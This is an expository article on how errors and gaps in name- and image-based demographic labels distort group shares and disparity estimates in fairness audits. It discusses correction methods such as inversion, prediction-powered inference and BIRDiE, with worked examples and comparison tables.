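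In *The Legibility Gap*, Wang, Cervantez and colleagues (August 2026) ran the names of 4.5 million scientists through gender-guesser, a free tool with a list of names that native speakers checked. The tool returned a gender for around 90% of Italian, English, German and Nordic names, but for only about 10% of Thai, Indonesian, Korean and Chinese names. Three other gender tools produced a similar pattern.

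These figures measure coverage, not how many of the labels were right. Another tool inferred the scientists' cultural origins, also from their names. That tool may have mislabeled some people, but hardly enough to create an 80-point gap.

A tool's coverage can fall because a name is missing from its list or because the list shows that both women and men use the name. Wang and colleagues put both kinds of name in a single category, "gender-blind". A longer list would help only with the missing names, so Lockhart and colleagues suggest that tools report the two kinds separately.

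#### When authors use the labels to choose whom to cite

Low coverage can also affect whom researchers cite. Some papers now include a citation diversity statement, in which the authors use a name-based tool to report what share of the people they cite are women. Wang and colleagues compared 216 such papers with 432 similar papers without a statement. Women's names made up 30.8% of citations in papers with a statement and 23.8% in those without. The share of men's names was about the same in both groups, but gender-blind names were 8.6 percentage points less common in papers with a statement.

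The study concludes that women whose names lose their gender cues receive fewer citations in these papers. The citation data alone can't show this, because nobody knows which of the people with gender-blind names are women. Authors who write such statements may also have cited differently before they wrote them.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which participants from China, South Korea, Italy and Germany read short profiles of scholars, with first names in Latin letters, and picked six for an advertisement. Some then learned what percentage of their picks were women, before everyone chose a seventh scholar. This feedback raised the share of participants who chose an Italian or German woman from 7.8% to 21.4%. The share who chose a Chinese or South Korean woman rose by only about 2 points, which could be chance. The Chinese and South Korean participants showed the same pattern,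 so unfamiliarity with East Asian culture can't be the whole explanation. They probably couldn't identify the women from the Latin spellings either.

### The accuracy ceiling for 10,000 Chinese names

Language models might get around these limits because they cover far more names than any list. Pipal and colleagues tested this on 10,000 Chinese given names in Pinyin, the standard Latin spelling of Mandarin. A dataset of about 30 million shareholders of Chinese companies showed how many women and men had each name. The researchers took equal numbers of names from four groups, ranging from mostly female to mostly male, so the sample contains more ambiguous names than a typical list of people would.

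They scored each tool in two ways. Majority agreement is the share of labelled names for which the tool gave the gender more common among people with that name. Individual accuracy is how often the label would be right for a person with that name. If 60% of the people with a name are women, the label "woman" scores 100% on majority agreement and 60% on individual accuracy.

| Tool | Names labelled | Majority agreement | Individual accuracy | Ceiling for these names |
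|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genderize.io | 79.3% | 70.4% | 64.8% | 79.0% |
| "gender" package for R | 3.8% | 56.5% | 55.7% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4% | 87.7% | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2% | 85.1% | 78.9% | 85.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6% | 81.7% | 75.3% | 84.2% |

The language models scored much higher than Genderize.io at least partly because they labelled far fewer names, and easier ones. On the 735 names that both Haiku and Genderize.io labelled, each agreed with the majority gender 85.4% of the time. On the names that both Gemini and Genderize.io labelled, Gemini kept part of its lead, with 87.7% against 80.9%. Gemini also labelled about a quarter of the names that Genderize.io couldn't, with no loss of accuracy. But its coverage is a serious limitation for an auditor who needs to count women, because it labelled only 41% of the mostly female names "female", compared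 with 62% for Genderize.io.

#### Why no model can pass the ceiling

The last column of the table gives the highest individual accuracy that any tool could reach from the name alone. Take the name that 60% women and 40% men share. Every one of these people gives the tool exactly the same input. If it answers "woman", it is right for 60% of them, and if it answers "man", for 40%. It could also mix its answers and say "woman" with some probability *q*. Its expected accuracy would then be

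0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*

This is highest when *q* is 1, which means always answering "woman", and the result is still only 60%. In general, if a share *p* of a name's bearers are women, the best possible accuracy for that name is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. The ceiling for *n* names is the average of these values:

Ceiling = (1/*n*) Σ max(*p*ᵢ, 1 − *p*ᵢ)

The ceiling for the 10,000 names is 79.7%. A larger model or a longer list can estimate *p* more precisely, but knowing that the share is exactly 60% doesn't identify which bearers are women. The tested models were small or fairly old. The best models of late 2026 may get closer to the ceiling, but they can't exceed it.

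The results show both kinds of error. For the most ambiguous names, where the majority gender accounts for 50% to 60% of bearers, every tool had an individual accuracy of 51% or 52%. The highest possible accuracy was 55.5%, so even a perfect tool would have done only slightly better. For names with a majority above 80%, Gemini agreed with the majority 95.7% of the time and Genderize.io 80.5%. Genderize.io's errors on those names come mostly from poor data about Chinese names, and better data could correct many of those errors.

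The ceiling depends on the group of people. The shareholders are not a random sample of the Chinese population, and many of the same names would have a different share of women in a list of nurses. An audit of ordinary people would also include fewer ambiguous names, so its ceiling would probably be higher.

A tool needs more than a name's Latin spelling to label gender more accurately. A country is the easiest information to add, but it helped little in two studies. When Pipal and colleagues told Genderize.io that the names were Chinese, majority agreement rose by only 3 points, and coverage fell from 79% to 50%. Van Buskirk and colleagues guessed each person's country from their full name, then applied that country's naming habits to names like Andrea. This didn't consistently improve the labels, and made them worse in one of the three datasets. The original Chinese characters would be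 more useful, because they would separate many of the women called Zhang Wei from the men.

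## How label errors distort a group's share

The error in a group's published share depends on which mistakes the tool makes and on how large the group really is, so an auditor can't work it out from the tool's error rate alone. A tool that mislabels 3% of photographs can get one group's share almost exactly right and put another's at more than twice its true value.

### Missed members and false labels

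Suppose the auditor wants to know how many of the 10,000 photographs show people over 80, and the true number is 200 (2%). Suppose also that the tool labels everyone, with a hit rate of 90% (it correctly labels 90% of the people over 80) and a false-label rate of 3% (it labels 3% of everyone else as over 80).

The tool finds 180 of the 200 people over 80. It also wrongly labels 3% of the other 9,800 people, or 294, as over 80. The auditor therefore counts 474 people and reports a share of 4.7%, more than twice the true share of 2%. Of the people counted, 62% are not over 80.

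The general formula is

measured share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-label rate

In the example, 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.047. The table applies the same two rates to groups of other sizes, again in 10,000 photographs.

| True share | Correct labels | False labels | Measured share | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 | 294 | 4.7% | 96.9% |
| 10% | 900 | 270 | 11.7% | 96.3% |
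| 23% | 2,070 | 231 | 23.0% | 95.4% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 150 | 46.5% | 93.5% |
| 80% | 7,200 | 60 | 72.6% | 91.4% |

The tool overstates the share of small groups and understates the share of large ones. A small group has few members to miss, while thousands of other people could be mislabelled as members. In a large group, misses outnumber false labels. The two kinds of error cancel out at only one group size. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (Kloos, Karch and colleagues, 2023) gives that size as the false-label rate divided by the sum of the false-label rate and the miss rate, which here is 0.03 / 0.13, or about 23%.

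Overall accuracy is a poor guide to these errors. It is highest in the top row, where the measured share is furthest from the truth in relative terms. An accuracy of 96.9% means 314 mistakes in 10,000 photographs, which is more than the 200 photographs in the group.

Adding more photographs does not remove this error, because it is systematic. Kloos and colleagues describe a tool that is right about 98% of roofs with solar panels and 97% of roofs without them. In a town of 1,000 houses, 100 of them with panels, it counts 125 houses with panels. In a city ten times as large, it counts 1,250 instead of 1,000. For the people over 80, the standard 95% interval runs from 4.3% to 5.2%, well above the true 2%.

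Label errors also make changes in a group's share look smaller. If the share of people over 80 doubled from 2% to 4%, the measured share would rise from 4.7% to 6.5%, an increase of just over a third. Teo and Cheung (2021), in *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, call a similar pattern the "pinching effect". They drew sets of celebrity photographs with known shares and ran classifiers of varying accuracy on them. The less accurate classifiers made very unbalanced sets look more balanced than they were and perfectly balanced sets look slightly unbalanced.

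### A test on generated faces

Auditors of image generators rarely know a group's true share, so they can't see how far off their measurements are. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, paid crowdworkers to label about 9,000 faces from each of the generators StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. They then ran classifiers on random batches of these faces and compared the results.

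Crowdworkers labeled 64.2% of the StyleGAN2 faces as women. A classifier that correctly labeled 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men, or about 97% on average, put the share at 61.0%, which is 3.2 points too low, a relative error of 4.98%. The formula above predicts nearly the same figure, 61.4%. A weaker classifier, with 86% average accuracy, put the share at 53.2%, which would make a clearly unbalanced generator look almost balanced.

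The Stable Diffusion results show how much a group's size affects the relative error. The classifier, CLIP, matches pictures with text and had an average accuracy of 98.7%. When the prompt asked for the face of "a person", 54.8% of the faces were women and CLIP measured 55.6%, a relative error of 1.5%. For "an individual", only 18.6% were women and CLIP measured 20.3%, a relative error of 9.1%. This is almost twice the relative error in the StyleGAN2 test, even though CLIP was more accurate than the classifier used there.

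#### Were earlier improvements real?

Researchers trying to make generators more balanced had reported relative improvements of 2.35%, 0.75% and 0.32% over earlier methods. Teo and colleagues argue that these improvements are in doubt because all three are smaller than 4.98%. The smallest, from an earlier paper of their own, is a change in a group's share from 42.43% to 42.57%.

The comparison with 4.98% is slightly unfair, because a classifier that makes the same errors on two generators shifts both measured shares in much the same way, and the more balanced generator will usually still look more balanced. Errors are a bigger problem when their rates differ between generators, as the supplementary data suggest they do. The 97% classifier correctly labeled 94.0% of women and 98.4% of men from StyleGAN2, but 95.7% of women and 96.6% of men from StyleSwin.

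If both generators produced 64.2% women, this classifier would label 60.9% of StyleGAN2's images and 62.7% of StyleSwin's as women. That relative difference of 2.9% would come entirely from the classifier's errors, and it is larger than any of the three improvements. The errors would probably differ less between two versions of one generator, so the 2.35% improvement may be real, but the two smaller ones are hard to trust.

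### Working backwards from the measured share

An auditor who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true share:

true share = (measured share − false-label rate) / (hit rate − false-label rate)

For the people over 80, this gives (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.02, the correct share. Epidemiologists have used this calculation, called inversion, since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With more than two categories, the auditor replaces the two rates with the confusion matrix and solves several equations at once.

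CLEAM, the correction that Teo and colleagues propose, runs the classifier on 30 batches of 400 faces, averages the measured shares and applies the same inversion to the result. It also calculates the usual 95% interval from the variation between batches and inverts both ends. The estimate for StyleGAN2 was 63.8%, with an interval from 62.9% to 64.6%, and the relative error fell from 4.98% to 0.62%. Even with the weaker classifier, the correction raised the estimate from 53.2% to 63.6%.

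The correction also worked in a harder test on celebrity photographs. Teo and colleagues built a set with 90% of the people in one age category and 10% in the other, and used a classifier that was right about 80% of the time. The raw count put the larger group's share at 69%, and the corrected count put it at 90.5%. When the set was split evenly and the classifier erred about equally in both directions, the raw count was slightly closer to the truth because the errors happened to cancel.

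CLEAM computes its interval as if the error rates were known exactly, although Teo and colleagues measured them on real photographs and applied them to generated faces. In their tests, the rates for real and generated faces nearly matched, but this was an easy case because StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin were trained on celebrity portraits and produce similar ones.

#### When the error rates come from other pictures

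Suppose the auditor takes the 3% false-label rate from the tool's published test, but the rate on these photographs is really 5%, perhaps because they are blurrier. The tool now labels 180 + 490 = 670 people as over 80, or 6.7%. Inversion with the published rates gives

(0.067 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 0.043

The "corrected" share of 4.3% is closer than 6.7% to the true 2%, but still more than double it. If the real false-label rate were 1%, the same calculation would give a share slightly below zero.

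For a group this small, each percentage point of error in the false-label rate shifts the estimate by about 1.1 points. The hit rate matters much less. If it were really 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would fall only from 2.0% to 1.8%. The hit rate matters more for a group that makes up most of the dataset.

Error rates can differ widely between kinds of pictures, as NIST found when it tested age estimation on arrest and visa photographs. Such changes are a problem for many methods of estimating a group's share. In the experiments in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), many methods worked when a group became more or less common, but not when the data changed in other ways. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, 2021) still recommends such methods for fairness audits. One advantage is privacy, since they estimate a group's share without having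 to decide who belongs to it.

Inversion also works badly when the tool is weak, because it divides by the difference between the hit rate and the false-label rate. An error in the measured share grows by about 15% when those rates are 90% and 3%, but becomes five times as large when they are 60% and 40%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines the same problem where a language model grades the answers of other models. In simulations with a weak grader, correcting two models' scores with the same error rates made the comparison between them worse than no correction when the grader's actual error rates for the two models differed enough. In a test with biology questions, the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. An auditor who corrects the shares of two image generators with one set of error rates runs the same risk.

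### Hand-labelling a random sample

Measuring the errors on the audited photographs is safer. The auditor could pick 500 of the 10,000 at random and pay people to label them. The sample has to include photographs that the tool did not label as over 80, because checking only the 474 it labeled as over 80 would remove the false labels but not find the 20 people over 80 it missed.

The correction uses the annotators' labels as the truth, so it can only recover the share that annotators would have reported if they had labeled the whole dataset. Any bias the annotators all have remains in that estimate.

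The simplest approach is to ignore the tool and use the hand labels alone. About 10 of the 500 people will be over 80, though by chance the number could easily be 7 or 14. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one random sample to the next, is about 0.6 percentage points.

Prediction-powered inference also uses the tool's labels. In its basic form, the auditor takes the share of the other 9,500 photographs that the tool places in the group, then adds the average difference between the human and tool labels in the sample (human minus tool). The tool's share will be around 4.7% and the average difference around −2.7 points, which gives about 2%. This estimate has no systematic error, however biased the tool is, and it doesn't require error rates from elsewhere. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, compared it with intervals computed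 by treating a model's predictions as true. Those intervals missed the true value in all the paper's applications.

For the people over 80, however, the basic version has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which makes it less precise than the hand labels alone. The tool will wrongly label about 15 of the 500 people as over 80 and miss about one who is, so it will disagree with the annotators on about 16 photographs. Using the tool reduces precision because the number of disagreements varies more from sample to sample than the number of people over 80, which is only about 10.

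#### Tuning how much the tool counts

*PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the tool's labels a weight, λ, that depends on how useful they are. In words, the formula is

estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (tool's share in the rest − tool's share in the sample)

The estimate uses only the hand labels when λ is 0 and is the basic version when λ is 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ and, with a suitable λ, at least as precise as one from the hand labels alone.

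The best λ for the people over 80 is about 0.36. Suppose the annotators label 13 of the 500 people (2.6%) as over 80, while the tool's share is 5.6% in the sample and 4.7% in the rest. The sample probably contains too many old people by chance, so the estimate should come down:

2.6 + 0.36 × (4.7 − 5.6) = 2.3%

A λ of 1 would have given 1.7%, which overdoes the adjustment.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the precision of each method. The table uses them to show standard errors, in percentage points, for 500 hand labels and 9,500 tool labels, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-label rate of 3%.

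| Method | Group is 2% | Group is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion, with error rates from the sample | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Basic prediction-powered estimate | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Hand labels alone | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Tuned prediction-powered estimate | 0.5 | 1.2 |

With tuning, the tool's 9,500 labels are worth about 1,300 extra hand labels for a group that makes up half the dataset, but only about 230 for one that makes up 2%.

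Inversion performs worst for the small group even when the error rates come from the right photographs. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, inversion is less precise than the basic prediction-powered estimate for any imperfect tool that does better than chance. When they tested the methods on people's choices between chatbot answers, with language models as the imperfect labellers, the intervals from inversion were about three times as wide as those from tuning. In some comparisons, the raw count's 90% intervals never contained the true value.

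The table assumes that the auditor uses the best λ, but in practice λ has to be estimated from the data. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that the auditor then uses the same small sample to estimate both the share and how useful the tool is. With only about ten people over 80 in the sample, the auditor may not get the full gain from tuning. To plan for this, auditors can use the formulas and free software from *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to work out how many hand labels a study needs.

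The sample size needed depends on the claim. For *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of 8,100 generated images, one author checked 50 of the classifier's gender labels and agreed with 48. Two errors in 50 are consistent with a true error rate of about 0.5% to 14%. Even an error rate of 14% would not undermine the audit's main result, that the classifier labelled 76.4% of the images male, because an evenly split set would produce that figure only if the classifier mislabelled more than half of the women. But a check of 50 labels could not support a claim about a group that makes up 2% of the images.

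### Tests that allow for uncertain labels

Audits often judge whether a dataset matches a target, such as half women or the world's age distribution. Ordinary significance tests ignore label errors, so Lafargue and colleagues propose two tests that account for them.

Their parity test uses the classifier's accuracy for the category being tested. If that accuracy is 97%, the test replaces a random 3% of the classifier's labels with random draws from the target distribution, then runs three ordinary statistical tests on the result. It repeats this many times and takes the median p-value for each test. (A p-value is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if the dataset really matched the target.) The majority of the three tests decides the verdict.

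Lafargue and colleagues tried this procedure on 10,000 generated faces and 1,500 photographs from CelebA. In 135 comparisons, it accepted the target 20 times when it accounted for label errors and 6 times when it did not.

The replacement step always moves the measured share towards the target, whether the classifier's errors made that share too high or too low. Suppose the target for people over 80 is 2%, and the true share in the auditor's photographs is also exactly 2%. The measured share is 4.7%, and replacing 3% of the labels leaves it at 4.7% after rounding. The test would still firmly reject the dataset, even though it meets the target. If the target were 4.7%, the test would probably accept the dataset, although the true share is only 2%.

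A worse classifier also makes the test easier to pass, because it replaces more of the labels with draws from the target. If a group's measured share is 10% and the target is 15%, a classifier with 80% accuracy would raise the share to 11% before the test begins. This is awkward for a method that Lafargue and colleagues hope companies will use when certifying their training data under the EU's AI Act.

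For the generated faces, the parity test wrongly rejected the target in only 4 of 75 cases, judged against the verdicts from fully hand-labelled data. But most groups in that dataset were so far from their targets that almost any test would have rejected those targets, so the result is weak evidence of how the test performs in close cases.

A second test checks whether two groups have the same make-up, for example whether women and men in a dataset have the same mix of skin types. Allowing for label errors changed 88 of 126 verdicts, and made 84 of them more lenient. Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge that this test leans towards finding no difference. They accept this because too many false alarms might discourage people from using the test, though a regulator might prefer false alarms to missed differences.

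An auditor with a random hand-labelled sample can test the target more directly by checking whether the interval around the tuned estimate contains it. In the example, an estimate of 2.3% with a standard error of 0.5 points gives a 95% interval from about 1.3% to 3.3%. This interval excludes the raw count of 4.7% and contains the 2% target, but it also contains 3%. The auditor therefore can't conclude that the dataset matches the target, only that they found no mismatch with 500 hand labels. Reliably distinguishing 2% from 3% would take more than 1,000 hand labels.

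## How wrong and missing labels distort differences between groups

Many audits compare groups, for example to see whether a system fails more often for women than for men. If a tool puts some people in the wrong group, the groups usually look more alike than they are. Missing labels can also distort the comparison, sometimes making a difference look larger. For race in the United States, a method called BIRDiE can recover most of a hidden difference from surnames and addresses, but it depends on an assumption that is much harder to defend for photographs.

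### Why mixing groups shrinks a gap

Suppose an auditor tests a face recognition system on 5,000 men and 5,000 women. The system recognises 95% of the men and 85% of the women, so the true gap is 10 percentage points. The auditor doesn't know anyone's gender, so they infer it with a classifier that mislabels 10% of each group.

Of the 5,000 people labelled "man", 4,500 are men and 500 are women. The system recognises 95% of men and 85% of women, so it recognises 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 85% = 94% of this group. By the same calculation, it recognises 86% of the people labelled "woman". The measured gap is 8 points, while the true gap is 10.

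Now suppose that only 1,000 of the 10,000 people are women. The classifier correctly labels 900 of them, but it also labels 900 of the 9,000 men "woman". Half the people labelled "woman" are therefore men, and the recognition rate for everyone with that label is 90%. The people labelled "man" are nearly all men, and the rate for that group is 94.9%. The measured gap is now about 5 points, although neither the classifier's error rates nor the system has changed.

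With two groups, the measured gap is

true gap × (share of "man" labels that are correct + share of "woman" labels that are correct − 1)

The factor is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 in the balanced case and 0.99 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.49 in the unbalanced case. Published tests usually give the share of women who get the right label, which is 90% in both cases. The auditor needs the share of "woman" labels that are right, which depends on the proportion of women in the data.

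Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues prove a formula for any number of groups. If πₐ is the share of people who belong to group *a*, *p*ₐ is that group's true rate, and *c*(*a*, *g*) is the share of group *a* that receives label *g*, then

measured rate for label *g* = Σ πₐ *c*(*a*, *g*) *p*ₐ / Σ πₐ *c*(*a*, *g*)

Both sums run over all the true groups. The measured rate for a label is therefore an average of the groups' true rates, weighted by each group's share of the people who carry that label. For "woman" in the unbalanced case, it is (0.1 × 0.9 × 85% + 0.9 × 0.1 × 95%) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 90%.

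With three or more groups, mixing can also widen a gap. Suppose the system recognises 95% of people under 40, 85% of people aged 40 to 59 and 60% of people aged 60 or over. If a fifth of the people labelled "40 to 59" are really 60 or over, the rate for that label falls to 80%. The gap between the two younger groups then appears to be 15 points instead of 10.

An auditor who knows the confusion matrix and the size of each group can reverse the mixing, much as inversion does for a group's share. With two groups, the auditor divides the measured gap by the factor above. In the unbalanced case, 4.9 / 0.49 recovers the true gap of 10 points, but the division also doubles the margin of error. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues derive a general limit on how much the correction can increase the variance. For two groups, the limit is about 1.6 times when 10% of the labels in each are wrong, and 25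 times when 40% are wrong.

### When label errors go together with the outcome

The formula assumes that, within each true group, label errors are unrelated to the outcome. The system must recognise mislabelled women at the same rate as correctly labelled women, and the same must hold for men. Otherwise the 900 men labelled "woman" might have a recognition rate quite different from 95%, and the calculation above would be wrong.

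This assumption is doubtful for photographs, because blur can make both the system and the gender classifier fail. Suppose that 10% of the photographs of each gender are blurred, and that the system recognises everyone in the sharp photographs and nobody in the blurred ones. Its true recognition rate is then 90% for both women and men. Suppose also that the classifier labels every sharp photograph correctly but labels every blurred one "man", like the vision-language models that defaulted to "male" for obscured figures.

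In a sample of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the classifier, which is right 95% of the time, labels 900 people "woman" and 1,100 "man". The system recognises everyone labelled "woman" but only 900 of those labelled "man", or 82%. The auditor would report an 18-point gap that doesn't exist.

#### Accuracy is a poor guide to the best classifier

*Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a more accurate gender classifier gives a better estimate of a gap between women and men. The researchers used UCI Adult, a public dataset about people's work, education and income, and trained a model to predict who earns more than $50,000. Among people who earn that much, the share the model identified differed by 11.5 percentage points between women and men. They then hid the gender column, inferred gender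 from the other columns with seven different classifiers, and measured the gap again.

| Gender classifier | Accuracy | Measured gap (true gap 11.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.5% | 12.4 |
| Logistic regression, all columns | 84.3% | 14.5 |
| Support vector machine | 83.8% | 20.5 |
| Small neural network | 83.4% | 10.3 |
| Logistic regression, three columns | 82.7% | 12.0 |

The least accurate of the seven classifiers came closest to the true gap. The table leaves out two versions of logistic regression, which gave 13.5 and 14.5. All seven had similar accuracy, so this doesn't show that a very poor classifier would do just as well. But the support vector machine nearly doubled the gap, even though it was less than a point behind the random forest in accuracy. Six of the seven estimates were too high, which random mixing of two groups can't explain. Awasthi and colleagues confirmed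 with a separate measure that the label errors in this dataset were related to the model's predictions.

They also show that a classifier with equal error rates for both groups can be the worst choice for measuring the gap between them, even if errors are unrelated to the outcome. Take equal numbers of women and men and a classifier that mislabels 30% of each. A 10-point gap then appears as 4 points. If the classifier instead mislabelled 60% of the women and none of the men, the total number of errors would be the same, but the gap would appear as 6.25 points. Everyone labelled "woman" would be a woman, so the rate measured for women would be right. The advantage is small when fewer labels are wrong. With 10% of all labels wrong, the gap would appear as 8 points if the errors were split equally and 8.3 points if they were all on one group.

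#### Correcting the gap with a few known cases

Awasthi and colleagues also tried dividing the measured gap by the shrinkage factor, which they estimated from a small sample of people whose group and outcome they knew. In one test on 2,883 English and German footballers from a video game, a model predicted whether each player earned more than the median wage, and a classifier guessed nationality from the player's name, with an error rate of 25%. The true gap averaged 14 points. The uncorrected estimate was off by 8.3 points on average, and the corrected estimate was off by 4.6 with a sample of 250 players. With a sample of 100, the corrected estimate was off by 5.4 points, while an estimate from those 100 players alone, without the classifier, was off by 8.4.

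The correction should work here because a player's name gives the wage model no information beyond nationality. On UCI Adult, where the errors were related to the outcome, the uncorrected estimate was more accurate than the corrected one, even with up to 1,000 known cases. The researchers got better results there by finding out the true gender of the people whose classifications were least certain.

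It is hard to measure a gap between groups without some people for whom both group and outcome are known. Awasthi and colleagues prove that without them, two datasets can look identical to the auditor even though one has no gap and the other has the largest gap possible. An auditor without such data has to rely on an assumption about how group, outcome and label are related.

### Weighting by label probabilities

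When comparing groups, an auditor can replace hard labels with the fractional counts that Kozlowski and colleagues recommend. Someone with a 70% probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a person in the average for Black people and 0.3 in the average for white people. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) compared this method with hard labels in lending. US lenders generally can't require applicants for credit cards or car loans to state their race, so regulators have checked for discrimination using BISG, which estimates race from surname and address. BISG helped support a $98 million fine against a car lender, and critics objected that it exaggerated racial gaps.

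Chen and colleagues use a small example to show how that can happen. A rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The auditor knows only where people live, so hard labels assign everyone in the rich neighbourhood to group A and everyone in the poor one to group B. The table gives the gap in loan approval, in percentage points, under three lending policies. The first two policies come from the paper, and the third reverses the preference in the second.

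| Lending policy | True gap | Hard labels | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favours group B by 10 points within each neighbourhood | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Favours group A by 10 points within each neighbourhood | 30 | 54 | 22 |

Hard labels exaggerate the gap under all three policies because they lead the auditor to compare neighbourhoods instead of groups. People from group B who live in the rich neighbourhood get loans, but the auditor counts them in group A.

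Weighting is exactly right under the first policy, where neighbours have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. It fails under the other two because it spreads each neighbourhood's approvals evenly over both groups, and so misses any difference between neighbours. Chen and colleagues prove that this is its only source of bias in large samples:

weighted rate for a group − true rate = −(average covariance between membership and outcome, among people with the same proxy data) / (group's share of the population)

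Under the third policy, the covariance between belonging to group A and getting a loan is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.021 in each neighbourhood. Group A makes up half the population, so its weighted rate is too low by 0.021 / 0.5 = 0.042, or 4.2 points. Group B's rate is too high by the same amount, so the estimated gap between the groups is 21.6 points instead of the true 30.

Fabris describes weighting as a remedy for exaggerated gaps, provided the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the people given a 70% probability belong to the group. The probabilities in this example are perfectly calibrated, yet weighting gets two of the three gaps wrong.

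#### Seventeen million mortgage applications

Chen and colleagues then used about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which the applicants' race was known. The public data contain no surnames, so they estimated race probabilities from the racial makeup of each applicant's census tract, a small area used for statistics. Hard labels overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting by the probabilities understated them.

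The hard labels exaggerated the gap in loan approval rates mainly because of which applicants they left unlabelled. A strict cut-off labels an applicant as Black only if nearly everyone in the tract is Black, and Black applicants in those tracts were approved less often than Black applicants elsewhere. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63% and exaggerated the gap further. Weighting underestimated the gap because white applicants in most places had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

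If an auditor knows that one group does better even among neighbours, the true gap between the two groups is probably larger than the weighted estimate. The auditor can't draw the same conclusion from hard labels, because their error can go in either direction and changes with the cut-off.

Weighting is a good choice when the probabilities use everything that affects the decision. For example, an algorithm that sees only an applicant's income and address can't treat two people with the same income and address differently. If the auditor estimates race from the same information, weighting won't miss any difference in how the algorithm treats racial groups.

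### How BIRDiE uses surnames

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), which assumes that two white people in the same place are equally likely to register as Democrats whether their name is Smith or Thomas. Weighting assumes instead that two people called Smith in the same place are equally likely to register as Democrats even if one is Black and the other white. That is implausible, because race affects politics in many ways that surname and address don't capture.

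This makes it possible to work out the rate for each race from the differences between surnames:

P(outcome | surname, place) = Σ P(outcome | race, place) × P(race | surname, place)

The sum runs over the racial groups. The auditor can measure the left side directly and get the last factor from BISG, so only the rates for each race are unknown.

Suppose that in one town, 90% of the people with one surname are Black and 10% are white, and 65% of them are registered Democrats. Another surname belongs to equally many people, of whom 20% are Black and 80% white, and 30% of them are Democrats. If *B* and *W* are the unknown rates for Black and white voters, then

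0.9*B* + 0.1*W* = 65%

0.2*B* + 0.8*W* = 30%

The solution is *B* = 70% and *W* = 20%, a gap of 50 points. Weighting the same data gives 59% and 34%, a gap of 25 points, because it counts each surname's Democrats towards both groups in proportion to the surname's racial mix.

Real data contain thousands of surnames, many of them rare, and solving the equations directly can give impossible answers, such as negative rates. BIRDiE therefore models outcome and race together. It starts from the BISG probabilities and estimates the party mix of each racial group. It then uses each person's party to update that person's race probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. With the rates above, if a registered Democrat started with a 50% probability of being Black, the update would raise it to 0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 78%.

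McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on a million North Carolina voters, whose official records include self-reported race. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than white voters to register as Democrats. The estimated gap was 24.1 points with weighting, 32.5 with hard labels and 48.5 with BIRDiE, all based on the same BISG probabilities. Using census blocks instead of counties made the race labels slightly more accurate but hardly improved the estimates of party registration by race, so the choice of method mattered much more here than better labels.

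### A comparison on 19,998 voters

Pipal and colleagues, whose test of Chinese names appeared earlier, also made a broader comparison in the same state. They sampled 5,000 white, 5,000 Black, 5,000 Hispanic and 2,998 Asian voters, plus 2,000 who had reported another category. They ran the voters' names through ten setups of older tools and language models, then added each voter's party and age from the official file.

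The table covers the 17,998 voters in the four main groups. In the last column, a missing label counts as an error. Pyethnicity and ethnicolr, like rethnicity, process names letter by letter.

| Tool | Coverage | Accuracy among labelled voters | Share of all voters labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyethnicity | 100% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| BISG with census tract | 99.6% | 74.1% | 73.8% |
| Rethnicity | 100% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
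| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.7% | 78.6% | 71.2% |
| BISG with county | 99.5% | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| Ethnicolr | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Census surnames only | 99.9% | 63.5% | 63.4% |
| Predictrace | 85.3% | 63.5% | 54.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | 89.3% | 45.1% |

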